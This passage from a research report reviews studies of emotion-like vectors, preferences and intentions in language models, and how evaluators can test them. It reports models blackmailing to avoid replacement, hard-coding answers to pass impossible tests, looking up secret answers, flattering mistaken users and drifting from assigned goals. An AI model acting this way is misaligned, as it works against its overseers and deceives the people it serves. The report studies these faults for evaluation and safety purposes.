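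Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating was about 5 per cent with "desperate" steering at a strength of −0.1 and about 70 per cent at +0.1. Both figures come from steered models, so the difference doesn't show how much desperation raises cheating above its normal level. In the list-adding task, the rate rose from 30 per cent without steering to 100 per cent with it.

Steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so not every unpleasant emotion or disturbance to the activations leads to blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" made it more common, and the model then showed few moral doubts in its reasoning. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The researchers didn't count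 these disclosures as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

On the list-adding task, the model cheated both under "desperate" steering and with "calm" suppressed. Under "desperate" steering, its written reasoning was methodical and showed no visible emotion. With "calm" suppressed, the reasoning included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. An evaluator who relied on the text would have noticed something wrong only when "calm" was suppressed.

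A third test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or flatter them when they are wrong. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it. Steering away from them reduced it but made the replies harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. Steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it encouraged the user to paint healing and hope instead of disasters. Steering towards "calm" therefore reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy, so it did not make the model safer in every respect.

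### Doubts about the vectors and the steering

The vectors may represent something other than emotion, such as the plots of the stories Claude wrote. To check for this, the researchers steered the model with the vectors and asked it what had just happened. It still replied that the conversation had only begun, and did not recount events from the stories.

That rules out a crude mistake, but stories about desperate people tend to involve deadlines, debts and threats. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", so it may partly represent high stakes. An evaluator could make another vector from stories about people who stay composed in an emergency. If steering with that vector increased the rate of blackmail just as much, urgency would explain the result better than desperation.

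Steering can also push a model into a condition it would never reach by itself. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know the direction of steering agreed that the emotional tone had shifted as intended. Strong "angry" steering may likewise have simply damaged Claude's ability to plan, though Sofroniew and colleagues think extreme anger disrupted its planning.

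The objection is weaker against the results at a steering strength of 0.05. "Blissful" readings on the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are on the same scale as steering strengths, 0.05 is not much larger than the highest reading without steering, while 0.5 is more than ten times as large.

Runs without steering also provide some evidence. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings before the model began its reply. Six prompts is a small number, and they may differ in other ways that matter. But the pattern matches the steering results, and that match would be surprising if steering had only damaged the model.

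### Emotion vectors in other models

The closest replication so far repeated the work on vectors but not the steering. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the original procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose internal numbers anyone can download. A base model hasn't had the further training that produces an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories and checked 300 of them by hand. Of those, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

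In both models, the vectors differ mainly in valence, and their ordering agrees with people's ratings of the words (r = 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma). The next largest difference roughly matches arousal, or how intense an emotion is (r = 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma). In Gemma, though, the arousal correlation appeared only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

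This similarity to human ratings is weak evidence of emotion. Hollowell found much of the same structure in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before it considers context, where the correlation with valence was already 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues had predicted a similar result and treated the structure only as a check that their vectors were sensible.

Two other papers report that steering works in open models. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) tested eight emotions in three models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found that stronger steering produced more emotional text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But steering also sometimes made a Qwen model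 switch to Chinese, and the directions for "happy" and "sad" were not opposite in any of the models.

The lack of opposites may come from the method. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of all the emotion vectors from each one, so the results add up to zero and cannot all point roughly the same way. The vectors in the small models had an average similarity above 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, probably because they shared a component that this subtraction would have removed. Hollowell cites a study by Jeong in which such choices of method almost eliminated the agreement between results.

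In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) used a method much closer to the original on a model with 4 billion parameters, and did find opposites. For instance, "optimistic" and "upset" had a similarity of −0.83. The researchers, who work for the company Alias Robotics, also measured how steering changed the model's score in a technical test. Steering towards either "calm" or "desperate" raised the score by about two percentage points, while steering away from "calm" at one layer cut it by 71 per cent. The effects depended on the emotion, the layer and the strength of the steering, so a vector's name is a poor guide to what steering with it will do.

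None of these four papers repeats the blackmail or cheating experiments. The original study also appears not to have been peer reviewed, judging by how it is cited. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, lists it as a preprint. The later papers are also preprints, so independent reviewers may not have checked them.

### How long the state lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, so an active "desperate" vector doesn't show that the assistant has been desperate for some time. During a user's frantic message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's emotions. At the last token before the reply, they reflect the reply the model is about to write. Readings there predict the reply's emotional tone much better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). According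 to Anthropic, when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotion-like state. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from the model's activations, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

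A related search for hidden emotions instead found vectors that were active when a speaker denied or covered up an emotion that the situation suggested, as when someone insists that they aren't angry. Steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which is evidence against interpreting them as hidden anger in the model.

A language model could still have a lasting emotion without keeping it always active. Its attention mechanism lets it reuse what it computed at earlier tokens when that becomes relevant. Suppose a user mentions a bereavement, spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks for help with a speech. The "sad" vector might be inactive during the spreadsheet work and become active again at the speech, because the model draws on what it computed when it read about the death.

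The preference experiment shows this happening over a short distance. The researchers steered the model only on the words describing an activity, but the model's choice came at a later token, so the effect could have reached the choice only through attention.

Whether such a state counts as lasting depends on the theory. Sloman counts long-dormant grief as an emotion, so he would not require the state to be constantly active. But the model might instead recompute the emotion from the earlier words each time, which would be more like rereading a sad letter than still being sad. An evaluator could test which is happening by removing the "sad" vector from the activations at the tokens about the bereavement but keeping the words. If the later speech changed, the model had been using the stored emotion.

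### Which criteria for emotion the results meet

The criteria for emotion in the robot also apply to the language model, though the study didn't set out to test them. The table covers four of the six. It leaves out the other two because the study didn't measure what they require. The cut-off on importance requires a ranking of the model's concerns, and the temporal-difference error requires the model's running estimate of future reward.

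| Criterion | Closest evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the routine response | "Desperate" rose as the model's code kept failing and fell when a cheat passed | A comparison over many runs with tasks that go well |
| Appraisal | "Afraid" rose with the dose of painkiller, and "surprised" rose when a user's attachment was missing | Evidence that the model assesses events against motives of its own |
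| Pattern of modulators | With "calm" suppressed, the model's reasoning became agitated and kept interrupting itself | Measurements of attention, speed and level of detail |
| Perturbance | In some training runs, "hysterical" was active while the model kept rechecking an answer it had called final | A test of whether the model can stop when told to |

The failure criterion fits best, because the reading changed with the model's success at its own task. The appraisal results are harder to interpret because the overdose threatens the user, and a model could represent it as frightening without having any motive that the overdose affects.

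The preference results also show that these states are not pure modulators, because steering with "blissful" changed which activity the model chose. In this respect the vectors work more like the valences in Joshua Blue, which mark a concept as good or bad. The blackmail results are less clear. "Desperate" might act as a modulator, making the model hastier and less careful about how it avoids replacement, or it might instead make avoiding replacement matter more to the model.

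The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two core functions: interpreting situations in a way that depends on context, and reorganising processing in response. They accept that the results partly support the first. But they say that because brain-imaging studies find no consistent pattern for each emotion, a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear. However, each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, which hides any variation between individual cases. A researcher would have to compare the activations for separate instances of fear to find out how consistent they are.

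On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross write that the model doesn't narrow its attention, decide faster or lastingly change how it weighs information, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. The argument from structure is weak, because Psi also runs a fixed program and its resolution level still changes how that program treats a situation. A language model's attention depends on its activations, and the model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. But Goldenberg and Gross are right that the study didn't demonstrate these changes.

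An evaluator could test for these effects directly by giving the model a long report that contains a threat and, elsewhere, an unrelated error. If moderate steering with the "afraid" vector made the model respond to the threat sooner and overlook the error more often, that would be evidence of narrowed attention. The evaluator would also need to steer with other vectors at the same strength, since any disturbance might make the model miss errors. Until someone finds such effects, the results show that emotion concepts influence what the model does, but not that it has emotions in the sense used for the robot.

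### Whether the model only portrays a character

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that a language model can represent fear and attribute it to a fictional character, a user or the assistant it is playing, without being in a state of fear itself. A novelist can likewise write convincingly about terror while calm. Steering the model by strengthening its representation of fear doesn't settle whether it is in that state, because strengthening any concept that helps to predict text will change the text.

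Several of Sofroniew and colleagues' own findings support this. The vectors respond to the emotions of users and invented characters as well as the assistant's. When the researchers made separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker in a conversation, the results were much the same whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two people with ordinary names. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, already showed largely similar emotional responses. Further training mainly shifted these responses, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less so.

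Sofroniew and colleagues reply that dismissing the vectors as mere role-play is a mistake, because the model does its work by playing the assistant. If a model in charge of an email account writes a blackmail letter as the assistant, the letter is sent to a real recipient, unlike a letter written by a character in a novel. The representation of the character's desperation then helps cause a real action.

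The reply is enough for anyone who wants to predict or prevent the action, but it doesn't show that the emotion belongs to the model rather than to the character. On a functional approach, whose emotion it is depends on what counts as the agent. The agent that reads the inbox and sends the emails is the whole system: the model, its instructions and its tools. If the system's own failures cause a state that changes how it pursues its task, it makes sense to attribute the state to that system. In a story about a desperate tenant, the same vector would only represent the tenant's state.

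*Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly requires states that follow the system's own operating history and that human emotion concepts in the training text cannot fully explain. Two observations partly meet the first requirement. "Desperate" rose as the model's own code failed its tests, and it rose in a long programming session when the model registered how much of its token allowance it had used. But both events were evident in the text the model was processing, and a human character in the same position would also be desperate.

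In a fairer test, the evaluator would show the model the same run of failures either as the result of its own work or as a story about another programmer, then give it an unrelated task that it could complete honestly or by cheating. If "desperate" were equally active in both cases but only the model's own failures led to more cheating, the character objection would be much harder to maintain. If both versions had the same effect, the model would be reacting to desperate text regardless of whom it described.

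## Testing a language model for motives and intentions

When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between activities, its answers formed a ranking, and steering with emotion vectors changed that ranking. A motive includes a ranking, but it must also tend to produce action towards the outcomes it favours. An intention further requires the model to settle on something, keep to it when other options become attractive, and drop it when the reason for it no longer holds. A model can pass a test for one of these and fail the others, so an evaluator has to test for each separately.

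### Whether the choices are consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from answer to answer around an average μ, with variance σ². To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

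$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses *x* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long extracts from software projects.

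The order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and they found that the utilities fitted better when they averaged over both orders. An evaluator who asked in only one order would have recorded a preference that the model didn't have.

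Software logs are a mild test of whether context matters, because they are unrelated to the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task itself. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. One set of questions asked which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Comparing every pair of contexts for each model and question gave 300 comparisons, and the choices shifted reliably in 37 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices shifted most often, in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B.

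Trhlik and colleagues also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order when the context changed, but the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of 2.47 would turn that ten into about four or about 25, so a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of what a model would do in another.

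A model's preferences could be stable even if its choices vary, because a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose rather than what the model itself prefers. Anyone who argues this must also explain why the bare question reveals the model's own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question produced a distinct set of choices, not an average of the others.

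*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a single ranking lies behind a model's answers. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking, with the same kind of random noise on every outcome, it should prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule on every dataset, by more than chance could explain. A model that prefers A to C only 65 per cent of the time breaks the rule without producing a cycle, so this result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. The result also counts less against *Utility Engineering* than it might seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and a single ranking can then break the rule too.

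### Whether the model works for what it prefers

A model with consistent choices might still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. One test is whether it will give something up to get an outcome it prefers. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models play a game for points in which the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. But the points and the pain were both imaginary, so the models were again choosing between two descriptions.

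Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the work they produce. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and they chose that outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

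The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, excluding ties. A figure of 50 per cent means the condition made no difference.

| First condition | Compared with | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks highly | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to make an effort | The same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
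| The prompt calls the model "world-class" | The prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference, but a preferred outcome did not reliably improve their writing. In this respect the models resembled Berridge's rats without dopamine, which showed signs of liking rewards but not of wanting them.

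The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful promises are some evidence against this explanation, because they did lower the quality of the work. But training to refuse harmful requests could have lowered it without the models weighing any consequences. Alternatively, developers may have trained the models to do equally good work whatever the reward, as a conscientious doctor treats patients she dislikes as carefully as the others. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore shows that these preferences don't motivate better writing, but they might still affect whether a model accepts a task or how long it works on it.

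An evaluator could test persistence with a method that psychologists use on people and animals, in which each further reward requires more work than the last. The model would format tedious tables in return for an outcome, with more tables required each time, and could stop whenever it chose. If it worked longer for outcomes it had ranked highly, consistently across different wordings and tasks, the ranking would function as a motive.

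### How hard a model pursues a goal it has been given

Most language models at work get their goals from a prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue such a goal. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try, and a score for success alone mixes the two. They therefore defined goal-directedness as

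$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{result of acting at random}}$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading contained random error. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring ability, tested separately, would allow 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

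The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none was newer than early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

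The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly general about them, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The score doesn't show what other goals the models were pursuing. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving that goal very well.

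*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a check on the model's internal activations. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without making the task harder or easier, and it still performed well, although irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. They also tested whether they could read information about the goal from its activations before and after it reasoned. Finding this information would show that the model represents the goal, but showing that the model acts on it would require changing those activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

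### Which outcomes a model intends

An agent that works towards one outcome usually causes others too. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell which of these outcomes the agent intends. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been at least as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 10 and the loss of his garage at −4. The fire is then worth 6 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0.

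- **The payout:** If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than 6. Bob intended to get the payout.
- **The car:** If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would.

Guaranteeing both outcomes at once would also change Bob's choice. To keep the car from counting as intended on those grounds, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes the difference, and the payout is enough alone. In symbols, the main condition is

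$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y\,\text{fixed}}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did, here 6. The right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative if the outcomes *Y* were certain to happen anyway, which is 10 for the payout and 0 for the car.

Nobody can look up such values in a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The evaluator makes the outcome certain and checks whether the model acts differently. The researchers told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept steering towards "banana". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend "apple".

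The test can go wrong when the sentence that guarantees the outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. An evaluator could separate these effects by naming the explosive in both versions and changing only whether the user already knows how to make it.

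Even a clean result wouldn't show that the model had an intention in the sense used for the inspection robot. A robot that has only a selection threshold passes the test, because it also stops going to the charger if someone guarantees it a full battery, but it has never committed to anything. Ward and colleagues say their definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future. A positive result identifies what an action was for. To show that the model had settled on the action, an evaluator needs evidence from before the action and evidence that the decision persists.

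### Planning a rhyme

Poetry provides some evidence that language models plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could do this. The model could improvise, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme beforehand and writing towards it.

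Claude planned the ending of a rhyming couplet's second line before writing the line. At that point, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". If Claude had chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" should not have changed the earlier words.

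Smaller models seem to do something similar. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. However, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between predicting the coming rhyme from a model's activations and showing that the model uses that information. A researcher may be able to predict the rhyme from the activations at some point in the text even though the model doesn't use the information at that point. To show that the model uses it, the researcher has to replace those activations with ones from a run that is heading for another rhyme and check that the ending changes.

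Planning the rhyme fits part of Bratman's description of an intention, since the planned ending guides the words that lead up to it. But Claude was representing two endings at once, so it may only have narrowed down its options. The plan also lasts for only one line. An evaluator could test whether the model gives up the plan for a good reason by inserting words mid-line that rule out "rabbit". If the model then wrote towards "habit" instead, it would be revising its means while still aiming for a rhyme.

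### Keeping a goal and letting it go

Tests of goal drift cover much longer periods. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and each step simulated a quarter of trading. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with the goal, compared with the share it invested that way when nothing interfered. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2.

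In one experiment, the agent received emails and news articles in favor of the goal opposite to its own. Four models from 2024 all drifted from their goal when the prompt simply stated it. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted far less when the prompt told them to pursue the goal and ignore everything else.

A blindly committed agent would resist pressure perfectly, so a test for sound intentions must also check whether an agent can drop a goal when it should. Another experiment tested this by telling the agents to make money first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of making money, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were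 worse at selling their old polluting stocks than at choosing new stocks, so an evaluator who looked only at new purchases would have underestimated the drift.

Replacing the money-making phase with one token repeated to the same length removed most of the drift, so the length of the text doesn't seem to be the main cause. When nonsense replaced the agent's replies but the incoming messages stayed the same, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

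*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

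These experiments all use conflicts that the researchers wrote, so they can miss other ways an agent might lose a goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's context was. The survey also links goal drift to compaction, in which software shortens an agent's earlier text to save space. If the shortened version leaves out an instruction, the agent may abandon a goal even though nothing tempted it to.

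### Weights, prompt and written plan

The inspection robot keeps its intentions in one store. In an agent built on a language model, a motive or intention might be in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), in its prompt, or in the text it has written while working. An evaluator can find out which by changing one at a time.

| Place | How the state gets there | How long it lasts | What the evaluator changes |
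|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until someone retrains the model | The situation, with no goal in the prompt |
| Prompt | A developer or user writes it | As long as the prompt stays in the model's context | The goal in the prompt, with the same history |
| Written plan and history | The model writes them as it works | Until someone deletes or shortens the text | The plan, with the same prompt |

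GPT-4's advice to a user with a suspected heart attack shows a motive that probably comes from the weights, since the prompt contained no goal. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user said an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead. By Ward and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models take their goal from the prompt or from the history of their actions. They ran each model for 15 steps with the goal of profit, then changed the goal in the original prompt to low emissions without telling the model. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although no instruction to do so remained. Their goal effectively came from the record of what they had already done. The version of Claude Sonnet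 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched.

The places aren't independent, because a goal in the prompt has an effect only because training has made the model follow instructions. The rhyme fits none of the three rows, since the model holds it in its activations for a few words and never writes it down in advance. An evaluator who read only the prompt and the written plan would miss it.

### Adding an explicit store of intentions

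Some designers put a belief-desire-intention layer around the model so that they don't have to rely on it to keep its own commitments. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but a separate program selects which ones to adopt. An adoption filter checks that a goal is feasible, or requires a person to approve it, before the goal becomes an intention. A monitor then checks for failed conditions, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent should plan again.

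*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two systems of this kind. ChatBDI joins language models to Jason, an established platform for belief-desire-intention agents. In NatBDI, beliefs are sentences in ordinary language, and developers write a library of plans in a restricted form of English. A language model selects a plan by judging whether its conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. If a plan requires that "the lift is working" and the agent believes that "the lift has just arrived", the model has to judge whether the belief implies the condition.

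Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) developed NatBDI and tested it in a text-based world of school science experiments. They reported that agents with written plans were more efficient than agents that relied on machine learning alone. This result supports giving an agent good plans, but doesn't show that the agent keeps its commitments better. A more direct test would run the same model in Arike and colleagues' fund with and without a store of intentions, and compare how often it drifts and how promptly it switches. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) is closer to this question because it uses a controlling program outside the model to separate drift in commitments from another kind of drift on long tasks.

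A layer helps only if its intentions remain explicit. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, found that when researchers let a network learn the intentions, it mostly stores them implicitly, as lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. An engineer then can't look up what the agent has decided.

The layer also depends on the model's reports being accurate. If the model wrongly reports that it has sold all the polluting stocks, even a program with a strict commitment rule will drop the intention to sell them. Checking the fund's holdings would be safer.

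### A stated plan and a commitment

Without such a layer, nothing makes a model do what it has written. In Everitt and colleagues' block task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then continued without taking them. Similarly, the models in Menon and colleagues' study named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks.

An agent's stated goal is still some evidence of the goal it is following. Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of each run what goal they were following, and the agents that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. An evaluator can therefore treat a wrong answer as a warning, but a right answer doesn't show that the agent is acting on the goal it names.

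An evaluator has to interfere with a plan to find out whether it governs behaviour. Suppose a language model runs an office's maintenance desk. It has written a plan to have a plumber repair a leak on Thursday but hasn't yet confirmed the booking. For each of three changes, the table shows what the model should do if the plan is a commitment and what would suggest that it isn't.

| Change | If the plan is a commitment | What would suggest otherwise |
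|---|---|---|
| Another plumber offers Friday at a slightly lower price | The model confirms Thursday | It switches to whichever offer looks best at that moment |
| The caretaker repairs the leak | It drops the plan and tells the plumber | It confirms the visit because that was the next step |
| The evaluator changes "Thursday" to "Wednesday" in the written plan | It books Wednesday, or notices the change and asks | It books Thursday, so something other than the written plan is guiding it |

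A single run proves little, because the model might have kept Thursday for an unrelated reason. The evaluator should repeat each change with different wording and also make harmless edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the plan, to see how much the model's behaviour varies when nothing relevant has changed. If the model still books Thursday after a substantive edit to the plan, its commitment may be stored elsewhere, for example in an earlier email to the plumber. Removing that email too would show whether the model had been relying on it.

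## Tracing a fault to a motive, an emotion or an intention

Suppose a coding agent built on a language model has to write a program that passes ten tests, but the tenth is impossible to pass without cheating. After many failed attempts, the agent adds code that recognises the tenth test and prints the expected answer.

The agent may have cheated because it values the score and had no other way to raise it. Repeated failure may instead have put it into a desperation-like state, in which it takes shortcuts it would normally reject. Or it may still be carrying out its original plan to get all ten tests to pass, although the user has since changed the specification and no longer needs the tenth. The user would see the same program whether the cause was a motive, an emotion or an intention.

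### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can run the task again with one change and see whether the cheating stops. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change | The agent values the score | A desperation-like state has changed how it works | It is holding to a plan whose reason has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tenth test worth no points | It stops cheating | It keeps cheating while the failures continue | It keeps cheating, because the plan was to pass all ten |
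| Dampen the state by steering, with the same task and points | It keeps cheating | It cheats less or stops | It keeps cheating |
| Tell the agent that nobody needs the tenth test, but leave the points in place | It keeps cheating for the points | It may keep cheating until the state fades | It stops, unless it is blindly committed |

When the agent starts planning to cheat is also a clue. An agent that values the score might plan to cheat before it has tried anything, whereas an agent desperate over failure must have failed first. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2 Thinking to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. It looked up the answer in 76.8 per cent of runs. When it considered cheating, it usually did so late in its initial reasoning, but before it had made any guesses.

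The model's opening paragraph affected how often it cheated. When Aditya and Gerson had it continue from two different openings, it cheated in 65.3 per cent of runs from one and 37.7 per cent from the other. The model sometimes went through hundreds of paragraphs of possible methods and could have grown desperate as it reasoned, but desperation that builds up over a long search would not explain the gap between the two openings.

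In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, Gerson and Aditya tested whether the score matters by having models play a version of noughts and crosses against an opponent they could not beat fairly. A win scored 10 points and a loss scored −1. The rules also let the model buy a hint that gave it the best move. As hints became more expensive, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer of them and cheated more. At a price of 11 points, even a win with one hint left a model on −1, the same as a loss, and these three models almost never bought one.

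The models were therefore responding to the points. But if they had cared only about points, they would have cheated even when a hint lost them few points, because cheating lost them none. Gerson and Aditya suggest that the models may also have been somewhat reluctant to cheat. The fault would then depend on two opposing motives, and a developer could reduce cheating either by strengthening the reluctance or by changing the points.

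All three explanations assume that the agent understands what the user wants. A faulty test makes this uncertain, because the agent may conclude that the user wants the test to pass by any means. For this reason, *Steering RL Training* advises against using incorrect tests to study cheating. In the example, the evaluator should first tell the agent plainly that code written for one test is not acceptable. If the cheating stops, the original instructions may have been the problem, but the new rule may instead have outweighed a motive to score.

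### When one change affects two states

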